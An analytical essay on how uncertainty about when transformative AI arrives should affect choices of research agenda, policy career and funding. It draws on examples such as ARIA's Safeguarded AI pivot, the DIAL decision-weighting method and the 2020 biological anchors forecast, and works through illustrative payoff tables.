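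Some people plan around a single working date instead. The 2023 essay *A freshman year during the AI midgame* describes a decision to act as if within four years AI would require a substantial change in the writer's work, and three years after that would transform the world beyond recognition. The essay compares this to being a first-year undergraduate, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree. Planning this way creates urgency and sets a natural time to reconsider, but it ignores how valuable the work would be in 2045.

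### If everyone used the method

Kidd asked his readers to consider what would happen to the field if everyone followed his advice. One commenter worried that if the advice sent everyone to do PhDs, the wider machine learning community would have less safety research to engage with in the meantime. He granted that there would also be less low-quality research, and that papers from PhD students might attract more academics.

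The payoffs in the table depend on what other people do. If many researchers choose the slow build because it is worth 5.3 to each of them, they will eventually duplicate each other's work or compete for the same supervisors. Once that reduces the slow build's payoffs by a fifth, it is worth 4.24, and the next person should choose the quick start at 4.3. People with identical forecasts should then do different things. This is why Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about dates has even more implications for a community's portfolio of work than for an individual.

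Researchers can crowd into plans for some arrival dates and neglect others. One researcher, who had argued for several years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, complained that people had concentrated on plans for the 2030s because plans for the near future were hard to think of. He welcomed recent work on controlling near-term systems at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, as an exception. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes the opposite complaint, that people should also be working on things that would help if AGI is 20 or 50 years away. Both complaints could be correct if too many people are working on plans for the dates in between. It is easier for a researcher to find out how many others are working on a problem than when AGI will arrive.

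### Which problems depend on the date

In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) argued that improving timeline forecasts was less useful than it might seem. A technical researcher replied that better forecasts would help him choose which problems to work on. He agreed with much of the essay, including that forecasts would be hard to improve. But he guessed that between a quarter and a half of AI safety researchers were in his position, and he gave two reasons.

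His first consideration was the deadline. With five years left, he would probably scale up the most promising existing approaches, despite their flaws. With ten years, he would try to make conceptual progress that others could scale up later. With twenty, he would put more effort into building the field by clarifying its problems and mentoring people. He thought proportional differences mattered most, so the difference between 5 and 10 years was very relevant to his choice, and the difference between 20 and 25 was much less so. The delay formula for PhDs has the same property.

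His other reason was that the date is evidence about what kind of AI will arrive. He was confident that AI arriving within ten years would come from deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. If it took longer, other approaches would become more likely, so he would do more theory that applied to many kinds of system and make more bets on neglected areas of machine learning. For example, he considered aligning an AI built on a probabilistic programming language a poor use of resources at the time, but he might reconsider if he were confident that human-level AI was 50 years away.

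He conceded that it would be better to forecast directly how AI will be developed, and only thought that dates might be easier to formalise. That weakens the second reason for a timeline distribution, since someone who already knows which approach will succeed learns less from the date. It doesn't remove the argument entirely. In another discussion, a researcher gave the example of the world permanently losing the ability to make chips. That would delay AGI for reasons unrelated to its design, and the extra time would allow more efficient designs to overtake deep learning.

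That discussion was about *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post in which John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took nearly the opposite view. He claimed that timelines mostly don't affect which alignment research to do. In the comments he said that the difference between 10 years and 100 did not particularly matter to him, but that a real chance of AI taking off within about 18 months would. If the relevant period were about five years, he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100.

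Both researchers care about the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, but a precise forecast for the 2040s would be of little use to either. They disagree about how many different kinds of work are worth doing before then. The researcher who replied to Brundage had a different project in mind for each deadline, so the date mattered more to him.

### Two changes of agenda and a refusal to fund

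ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offers the clearest recent example of a team changing its research because of expected dates for AI progress. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, and had planned to fund a dedicated machine learning team to build the AI capabilities this would need. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), by programme director David Dalrymple, explains why ARIA cancelled the funding competition shortly before applications closed.

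Dalrymple had told colleagues that they would probably select no team, because he now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities soon. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's evidence was that every leading model in the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. Because of his shorter timelines, he wanted the programme's next work to have an impact sooner. He therefore favoured applications in information technology, where researchers get results faster, and suggested a formally verified firewall.

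ARIA had to judge whether general-purpose models would acquire particular skills before a new team could build them, in a programme due to end in late 2027. That timing was much easier to predict than the arrival of transformative AI, and a rough probability and a year of evidence were enough for the decision. By stopping, Dalrymple risked leaving the programme without a component it needed, but carrying on could have meant paying for something that was about to become available anyway.

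Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, that the sum was £18 million and went to the programme's mathematical tools instead. She says the programme's aims also changed partly for a reason unrelated to AI capabilities, which is that international agreement on the safety procedure it had hoped to establish had become less likely. As an example of what AI can now do, she cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's expectation about programming, but it is less direct evidence about the specialised mathematical work the cancelled team would have done.

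Dates played a smaller part in a change of direction by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a shift to problems with measurable results on today's models. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thinks AGI in two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would help by then. It regards AGI arriving that soon as the most important scenario to influence and among the easiest to prepare for, because today's models are better stand-ins for AI built in the next few years.

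But the team adds that it would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, and considers either reason sufficient to justify some of its general approach. It was also disappointed with progress on its original goal and had better models to study. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and felt it had learned little until it tested the technique on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, also concentrates on weak results and new opportunities, and doesn't use arrival dates as an argument. The team would probably have made most of the change even if it had expected AGI much later.

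The most detailed objection in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was to the ten-year limit and the reasoning that goes with it. The critic argued that important breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. In terms of the example, the critic thinks the slow build has a very large late payoff that nobody can estimate in advance. Google DeepMind accepts that this might be true and that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

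Funders can also use a date to reject research. One advocate of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, reports that several funders refused to support it because AGI would come too soon. He hopes it would produce people better able to solve problems like AI safety, but this would take decades. He points out that the funders' answer depends heavily on how likely they think AGI is within that time, which they hadn't stated. If a funder thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, a project that needs those 20 years has to be worth ten times as much as a quick alternative, compared with 1.7 times as much if the chance is 40%.

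### If AI can do the research

All of these comparisons assume that people do the research. If AI systems learn to do alignment research, they might complete in months a theory that would take people a decade, which would make starting it now less valuable. Dalrymple applied this reasoning to the team he didn't fund. Google DeepMind also recommends waiting on some problems, such as detecting deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind considers this problem extremely important but doesn't yet know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively.

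Waiting for AI to do the research works only if the AI can finish before people need the results. Suppose a theory needs ten years of human work, and AI that can do the same work ten times as fast arrives in four years. If nobody has started by then, the AI needs 12 months. If people have already done four years of the work, it needs a little over 7. The head start determines whether the theory is ready on time if the results are due between about 7 and 12 months after the AI arrives. If they are due later, the AI could do all the work itself in time, and if they are due sooner, the theory is late either way.

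A distribution over the arrival of AGI gives neither the speed-up nor the length of that interval. The interval may be short if AGI comes early. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that there would then be limited time to use the labour of controlled AGI before much more capable systems follow. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* rejects the argument that resources should move away from current work because researchers in the final stage will know more about how AGI works and so will obviously be better placed than today's.

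The prospect of AI systems that do research can also make some foundational work more valuable. ARIA moved its £18 million towards tools, and part of that programme consists of what Ammann calls long-horizon technical bets on theory and infrastructure. These include a common mathematical language for describing many kinds of system, and a way of storing and checking proofs that suits large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. She argues that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. In her plan, AI does most of the search for proofs, a small trusted program checks them, and people concentrate on checking whether the specifications describe what they want.

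In the earlier example, the slow build was worth only 1 if AGI came in 2030, because the theory would be unfinished. If AI systems could take over the unfinished theory and use it, that payoff would be higher. Even with a 60% chance of arrival in 2030, the slow build becomes the better plan once that payoff exceeds about 3.1. A researcher who wants to start slow work now can improve its chances by writing down definitions and intermediate results in a form others can continue from.

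## Policy careers: whether the date matters, and the date of what

Dates seem to matter more for policy careers than for research. A researcher can work out a theory at any time and leave it for others to use later, but people in policy can influence a decision only if they hold a suitable position at the time, and such a position can take years to reach. However, in 2022 Miles Brundage, who was working on policy at OpenAI and had spent about a decade in the field, argued that better timelines would change few of the actions that AI policy needed.

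### Brundage's argument and the replies

Brundage thought the right actions were mostly the same across a reasonable range of dates for AGI, though he accepted that people should act differently if it is one year away than if it is 100 years away. In his view, companies needed more rigorous ways to assess risk, governments needed to start on serious regulation, and both needed competent, well-intentioned staff. He thought all of this was worth doing as quickly as possible whatever the date, and that the risks of existing AI already justified much of it.

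Brundage also drew on David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology. People who intervene early lack the information to do it well, but the technology is harder to change by the time they have it. Collingridge recommended going step by step and choosing policies that governments can reverse. Brundage's experience made him doubt that using forecasts to get the information in advance would help much. In 2020 he and his colleagues were already confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images by 2022, because they knew what OpenAI and others were building. They were right, but this did little to prepare them, because people still had to examine the risks of each system, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated, and win over those who had ignored the forecasts. He concluded that having an impact requires "being there", in both space and time.

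That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his thesis when the choice is about a career. If influence depends on being there, someone deciding between a job now and several years of preparation needs some idea of when they should arrive. One reader similarly replied that policy careers are "back-loaded", with most of the influence coming late, so the earlier AI arrives, the worse they look compared with technical research. The same reader said that about once a week, in conversations about careers or community building, they concluded that it all depended on timelines.

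Another reply was that doubling the probability of AGI within ten years justifies spending twice as much for the same result on a project that helps only if AGI arrives by then. Brundage thought such spending was less sensitive to dates than it looked, but he said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

Brundage had asked for realistic cases in which a moderate difference in timelines led to substantially different policy conclusions. Campos (2022) offered some in *AGI timelines in governance*, which compared AGI arriving before and after 2030. If it arrived before 2030, he gave an 85% chance that the first organisation to build it would be one already trying, and a 70% chance that national government policy would not have strong effects. He therefore favoured corporate governance and promoting a security mindset inside AI companies. If AGI arrived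 later, he gave an 80% chance that some governments would have joined the race, and he thought general community building became more promising.

Campos thinks someone who expects AGI before 2030 should probably apply to a company instead of a ministry. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, whereas work on Chinese domestic policy, or on the policy of middle powers, matters more on medium and long ones. If he is right, the date matters more for choosing which country to work in than for deciding whether to enter government. Both writers rely mostly on judgement, and they disagree about US government work, the option that most American policy students are considering.

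### Forecasts as persuasion

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to convey the urgency of AI's dangers more effectively from a non-profit, since people often dismiss such warnings from industry as hype. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he recalled telling effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. He still thought that many policy actions were fairly independent of the exact timeline, but he had come to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, and that someone has to explain credibly why it is. His example was COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

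This is a reason to make forecasts for other people, but it doesn't follow that Brundage, or a student who asks him for advice, needs a forecast to choose a job. The two uses can conflict, because someone choosing a job needs their honest probabilities, including the chance that AI arrives late, while an advocate will be tempted to stress the earliest date that sounds credible. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that if a named year passes without incident, the public may write off whoever named it and the wider community they belong to. Brundage himself thought that policymakers might move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

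Two months later his career advice did depend on a date. In December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that within a few years companies would almost certainly build AI that exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain. He said anyone who could improve AI governance should do it immediately or in the next few months, and should not plan to have an impact several years later. He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States no later than the end of 2025.

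Congress did not meet that deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was still calling for mandatory national safety requirements and promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Someone who ignored Brundage and began a two-year master's degree in January 2025 would now be close to graduating, and the largest item on Brundage's list would still be undecided. They would have missed other decisions he named, such as the new US administration's first acts and the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage may have been right that those months were unusually important, but the student would still have plenty to work on.

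Some evidence supports his view of policymakers. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the US government early access to their models, so that a body in the Commerce Department could review them. Less than a year before, the Commerce Secretary had renamed the same body and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. An administration can evidently change course quickly. This doesn't show that a forecast caused the change, because officials may have reacted to what existing models could do. In 2022 Brundage thought existing capabilities were enough to raise the alarm.

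### Abandoning good projects

In an April 2025 essay, the head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI, attacked the whole discussion of timelines. The campaigner argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, that they should now be working on solutions, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth starting. But the campaigner conceded that a good estimate can be useful for outreach and for planning one's own work, and that some policy proposals depend more on dates than a pause does.

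The most specific complaint was that people give up promising projects because the largest benefits might not come until 2029. They treat their median date for transformative AI as a deadline after which nothing counts, and lose months looking for a faster project, which usually turns out to be worse.

Suppose a project would produce 1 unit of value in 2026, 2 in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and the person running it has a median date of the end of 2027 for the arrival of transformative AI. They drop the project because it peaks too late. Finding a replacement takes them half of 2026, and the replacement produces 1.5 units a year. By the end of 2027 they have produced 2.25 units, but the original project would have produced 3. Switching loses value even if AI arrives on their median date, and it loses more if AI arrives later.

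These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the original project producing something every year. Many policy projects do, since an organisation can brief officials while still growing. A campaign for elected office mostly doesn't, because a candidate has little power before winning. For a candidate, the chance that AI arrives before or soon after the election is still important to the decision.

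One reader agreed with the complaint about medians but strongly disagreed that people already know what they need to. The reader listed decisions that narrower estimates would improve:

- Advocates could choose their political strategy better if they knew whether the current US administration would make the key decisions.
- They could also judge how much to invest in public communication, which is worth more if the people who make those decisions will still remember what others said in 2025.
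- Students could weigh the benefits of graduate school against the cost of being absent at a critical time.
- Philanthropists have several reasons to spend later, and these become much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away.
- Technical researchers would know whether transformative models will resemble the ones they can study today.

Only the last of these is directly about the technology. The others depend on when people will make decisions about it, and most need only one or two probabilities. For the first, an advocate needs to estimate what share of important decisions will come before January 2029, when the current presidential term ends.

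The campaigner and the reader also disagreed about whether forecasts help persuade people. The reader thought forecasts had already made people in government pay attention to AGI. The campaigner replied that timelines cause panic and make it easy for people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it.

### Whether a policy career can be hedged

The campaigner's advice is easy to follow if some policy career does well whenever AI arrives. In 2025 an AI governance writer, defending people who had acted on the AI 2027 forecast despite its flaws, argued that there may be no such career. What is politically feasible in the next two to five years differs radically from what is feasible over two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might enter state-level policy or ally with the current administration as soon as possible. Someone who expects it in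 30 years might build expertise in industry or at a federal institution, or do research that becomes useful later. Doing some of each would probably go fairly badly in both futures. The writer concluded that even rough evidence about the probabilities and payoffs is therefore highly relevant.

We can test this with invented payoffs, assuming for simplicity that AGI arrives in either about five years or about 30.

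| Career | AGI in about 5 years | AGI in about 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Policy job now | 10 | 2 |
| Years of building expertise | 2 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If $p$ is the chance of the early date, taking the job now is worth $2 + 8p$ and building expertise is worth $10 - 8p$. Both are worth 6 at $p = 50\%$, and at any other probability one of them is worth more than 6. The compromise is always worth 4, so it is never the best choice.

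A rough probability is often enough to decide. At 20%, about Ord's figure for the next five years, building expertise is worth 8.4 and the job 3.6. At 60%, within the range implied by Kokotajlo's forecast, the job is worth 6.8 and building expertise 5.2. Someone who can't choose between the two forecasts and averages these probabilities gets 40%, which favors building expertise.

A cautious person could still prefer the compromise because it has the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best available in the same future. The compromise has a regret of 6 in both futures, while each specialised career has no regret in one future and a regret of 8 in the other. At a probability of 50%, however, the compromise has the lowest expected value of the three.

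The argument fails if the compromise is better than the governance writer supposes. With a payoff of 7 in both futures, it would be the best choice for any probability between 37.5% and 62.5%, and someone whose probability fell in that range would not need to refine it. It is therefore important to find out how much a mixed career gives up. It might be less than the table suggests, because a job chosen for an early date often teaches skills that remain useful later. Similarly, Forethought argues that supporting candidates for state office is more valuable if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, because they can go on to more influential offices. State politics was also among the governance writer's suggestions for someone who expects AGI soon.

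A community can hedge by dividing its members between the two options, which one person can't do. If half take policy jobs now and half build expertise, the average payoff is 6 in either future, compared with 4 if everyone compromises. This assumes that newcomers don't reduce each other's impact, which is plausible if, as the governance writer believed, neither kind of work has nearly enough people. Delaney thinks people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups make the same forecast.

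### When the important decisions happen

The reader who answered the campaigner had defined timelines as the distribution over time of the most important decisions about building transformative AI. The 2026 post *Timelines to what?* develops this idea into a method. It argues that the arrival of AI is a poor deadline because people will make important decisions both before and after it. They have probably made some already. Others will come around the time AI first poses a serious risk of human extinction, and if humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use what AI can do.

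The author therefore replaces the arrival date with a distribution of decision importance, which gives the share of all important decisions that falls in each period. The author then weights each share by leverage, the difference one person's work makes in that period, and calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

The worked example is a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The student does no useful policy work during the degree, but afterwards has 40% more impact per year than if they had gone straight into an entry-level job. The benefit disappears after 2036, when employers will care more about the rest of the student's career.

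If the deadline is the median arrival date, the end of 2033, someone who takes the job has seven useful years. Someone who takes the degree has five, each worth 1.4 years in the job, so the options tie. When the author uses a spread of arrival dates instead of the median, the degree barely wins.

For decision importance, the author uses rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed in conversation. They are later than his forecasts of AI capabilities, which the author summarises as about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. The author assumes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 has a third as much.

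| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Decisions after 2036 don't affect the choice, because the degree no longer helps by then. On importance alone, the job scores $15 + 25 + 20 = 60$ and the degree scores $1.4 \times (25 + 20) = 63$. With leverage included, the job scores $3 \times 15 + 25 + 20 = 90$ and the degree still scores 63, so the student should take the job.

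The following break-even rule and its results are not in the post. Let $e$ be the share of important decisions that falls during the degree, $l$ the share during the years when the degree helps, $b$ the yearly boost and $m$ the leverage of work during the first period relative to the second. The degree is better when

$$b\,l > m\,e.$$

With the author's figures, the condition becomes $0.4 \times 45 > 15m$, so the degree is worth taking only if $m$ is below 1.2. The author puts $m$ at 3, and with that much leverage the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to be worth taking.

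Moving just over two percentage points of importance from 2029–2036 to the period before 2029 would remove the degree's lead on importance alone, and nobody can estimate these shares that precisely. Kokotajlo's forecast would favor the job even with equal leverage, if all the important decisions fell in the presidential term in which AI arrives. His 28% for the current term would then replace Greenblatt's 15%, his 48% for the next two terms would replace the 45%, and the job would lead by 76 to 67.

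Choosing a different degree can matter as much as changing the forecast. If the decisions before 2029 are spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, a one-year degree with the same 40% boost scores $1.4 \times (22.5 + 45) = 94.5$ at a leverage of 3, slightly more than the job. A shorter degree might give a smaller boost, but 33% would be enough to match the job. The student could also take the two-year degree while working, which would be worthwhile if they kept up at least 60% of their normal policy work.

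The author regards a master's degree as a relatively flexible investment, because it remains useful if the early dates turn out to be wrong, and doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. Research aimed at late dates looks worse on this method. It too will compete with the work of many more people, and researchers also have to guess what AI development will look like by then. The author, who is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's programme, probably won't return to it.

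### Estimating importance and leverage

Forecasters who estimate decision importance instead of an arrival date don't have to agree on what counts as AGI or guess how long AGI takes to change the world after someone builds it. Some of the relevant dates are public, such as elections and the start of a new Congress. And because important decisions are spread over many years, moving the arrival date by a year or two may not change the shares much.

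In most other respects it is harder to estimate. A forecaster still needs a view on when AI will arrive, and must then judge what share of the important decisions will come before that. Importance has no agreed unit, so nobody will be able to check whether 15% of the important decisions came before 2029, whereas a clearly defined arrival forecast can eventually prove right or wrong. Greenblatt's shares are one person's rough estimates.

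Even people who follow AI policy closely have had trouble recognising an important period while living through it. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) says that organisations worried about advanced AI saw an opportunity for lasting political influence after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Two years later, Leicht thought the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. That same month, Brundage thought the next few months would be decisive. In September 2026 Lehane, who speaks for a company with a commercial interest in what Congress decides, announced that the policy window was open. They may all have been right about their own moment, but a student would have struggled to divide 100% probability between those moments in advance.

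The choice in the example depends most on leverage, which is probably the weakest input. The author took the leverage ratios from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they could be totally wrong. Like Ord, the author expects the problem to become less neglected. The author also says that if AI comes soon, people probably already know which companies and political leaders they need to influence.

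Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, however, estimate in a rough research note for Forethought that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover is 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, mostly because a slower transition carries less risk of extreme concentration of power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less in the early case, so a person has more leverage there only if they can reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more than in the later case. They find it plausible that well-informed policymakers who can act immediately meet this condition, but they think funders have more leverage if AI comes later. For work on improving the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, they favour focusing on dates more than ten years away.

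If the author's ratio of 3 measures only how much more risk a person can reduce, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves a ratio of 2.0 to 2.3, which still favours the job. The student's inexperience may require a larger correction. The example credits them with full output from the first day, but someone in their first policy job is not yet a well-informed policymaker. If they managed only 40% of that output in 2027 and 2028, and the degree would have spared them this slow start, the ratio of 3 would fall to 1.2 and the two options would tie. People who have recently held such jobs could tell the student how much influence a new employee has, and they can probably answer that better than anyone can estimate the importance of decisions in the 2030s.

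## The 2020 biological anchors forecast: a rough distribution or "I don't know"

In the early 2020s, the best-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive was *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, a 169-page draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Her median was about 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the report the landmark forecast of its period and says its date no longer seems plausible. The forecast is therefore a good test of whether a careful but badly wrong distribution is better than none.

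### How Cotra built the distribution

Cotra asked when someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and assumed that an AI would need about ten times as many to do the same work. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. How much more depends on what she called the model's horizon, which is how long it has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. She considered horizons of minutes, hours and years. She also used three reference points based on biology in other ways, and gave each of the six a weight.

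| Reference point | Computation for training, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain performs from birth to adulthood | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| What all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

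The remaining 10% went to none of them, and each figure is the centre of a wide range.

The other inputs determine when somebody can pay for this. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and Cotra assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years. She assumed better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP.

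Suppose training transformative AI would have taken $10^{33}$ FLOP in 2020, at a cost of ten quadrillion dollars. If the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every 2.5 years, each falls by a factor of 256 by 2040, and the cost drops to about $150 billion. Cotra assumed somebody would be willing to pay about $180 billion that year, which is just enough. This is a simplified version of the calculation. Cotra did it for the whole range of requirements and combined the results, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

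### The decisions it was meant to inform

Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks from transformative AI. On AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that her method had influenced his timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's views. He saw it mainly as a tool for people who start out assuming that transformative AI is far off and that they can ignore it.

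A foundation deciding whether to work on AI at all doesn't need a precise date. A 50% chance by 2052 and a 50% chance by 2035 are both good reasons to start. The date matters more to a foundation choosing between quick and slow projects, but in 2022 Alexander doubted that foundations often faced this choice. He could imagine changing his mind about whether to favour research that produces results in 30 years or in 5, but he thought funders had so much money that they would gladly support good projects of either kind.

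### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote his reply as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, including one with Open Philanthropy. His main objection was that Cotra's inputs might not describe the first transformative AI actually built. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they have no graph of the other two. Biology shows how much computation evolution needed, and engineers may use computation in a completely different way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was no better, and seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

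In the most popular comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended forecasts that start from computation. He argued that the computing power used in AI had grown by many factors of ten and human labour by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing power. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered evidence from chess. Modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. But when he asked what it took to match the best programs of 2015, software looked much more important, because the old programs gain too little from extra hardware. The measured value of better algorithms therefore depends heavily on how hard the task is, and Cotra's forecast later turned out to be most wrong about that value.

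Yudkowsky also argued that averaging over several methods does not fix a bad one. He gave the example of forecasting the end of the world from the IQ needed to cause it. Someone could combine five estimates of the highest human IQ with three estimates of the IQ required, put wide ranges around all of them, and still have nonsense. He worried that the report's many alternative calculations would make readers trust it more than they should.

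*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's 2026 review, explains when averaging does work. If a calculation has five inputs and each is off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. If one input has nothing to do with the answer, the error has no such limit. The essay's example is Cotra's figure for the computation performed during evolution. Nematode worms account for over 90% of it, and it is hard to see what the computation inside each worm has to do with how humans evolved. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest reference points cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible. This shows that the worms had little effect on the median, but it is no evidence that the median was right.

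Another complaint was that the model had enough adjustable parameters to produce whatever date sounded reasonable. According to a half-joking rule that Yudkowsky attributes to Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and the 2020 report's median of around 2050 fits this almost exactly. Past forecasts fit the rule less closely, with an average of about 25 years when the forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted a line to them. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less. So the report didn't lead everyone to thirty years, but people could get very different dates from it, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

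Yudkowsky's first example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who, according to the essay, predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Computers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. A defender of Cotra could say that Moravec forgot the computing power needed for training. Yudkowsky answered that nobody in 1988 could have known that AI would come to depend on a separate training phase requiring enormous computing power, so the right reply to Moravec was "I don't know", and he gave Cotra the same reply.

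Some readers thought this was unfair to Moravec. Christiano found that the passage was about when hardware would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine, which Moravec expected in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. Kokotajlo found a prediction in Moravec's book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038, which is also Ord's current median. Karnofsky thought that even if Moravec had meant 2010 to 2020, this was impressively good for a forecast made decades in advance, and much better than assuming that nothing would happen.

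### Whether acting reveals a distribution

Yudkowsky avoids naming years partly because he thinks timelines are bad for people's mental health. But he accepts that he must have an implicit probability distribution or else be acting incoherently, since anyone who plans gives some futures more weight than others. He therefore admits that his conduct points to a median well before 2050.

He concedes that acting implies some distribution, but not that writing the distribution down will improve it. He expects any such probabilities to be intuitive and not very good, and he thinks a person should admit this instead of building a model that hides it.

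Inferring a distribution from someone's behaviour is also harder than the admission suggests. Suppose a researcher turns down a slow project, worth 2 if AI arrives after it is finished and nothing otherwise, and takes a quick one worth 1 in either case. They are acting as if the chance of early arrival is above 50%. But if they believe the quick project would be worth 3 rather than 1 if AI came early, because few other people would be working on the problem, it is the better choice whenever that chance is above 25%. An observer who sees only the choice doesn't know how the researcher valued the quick project, so can't tell whether the choice implies a chance above 50% or only above 25%.

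Each choice therefore gives one bound on a probability, and only someone who knows the payoffs can infer it. Yudkowsky knows his own payoffs, so he can infer his median better than his readers can. A reader who copies his urgency may be copying his view of how hard the problem is as much as his view of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Whether doubt should push the median later

Yudkowsky expected people to tell him that he should be less confident and therefore move his dates later. He gave this argument to an invented character called Humbali. Humbali argues that someone with an early median puts more probability into each of the next few decades than Cotra did, so their distribution is more concentrated. He concludes that, to the extent that they might be wrong, they should spread their probability over more years, which moves the median later.

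Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is far more spread out than Cotra's, so by Humbali's measure it should be extremely modest, but it gives roughly a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali has to admit is overconfident. Someone who moves probability to distant years is therefore making a strong claim that AGI will not arrive soon.

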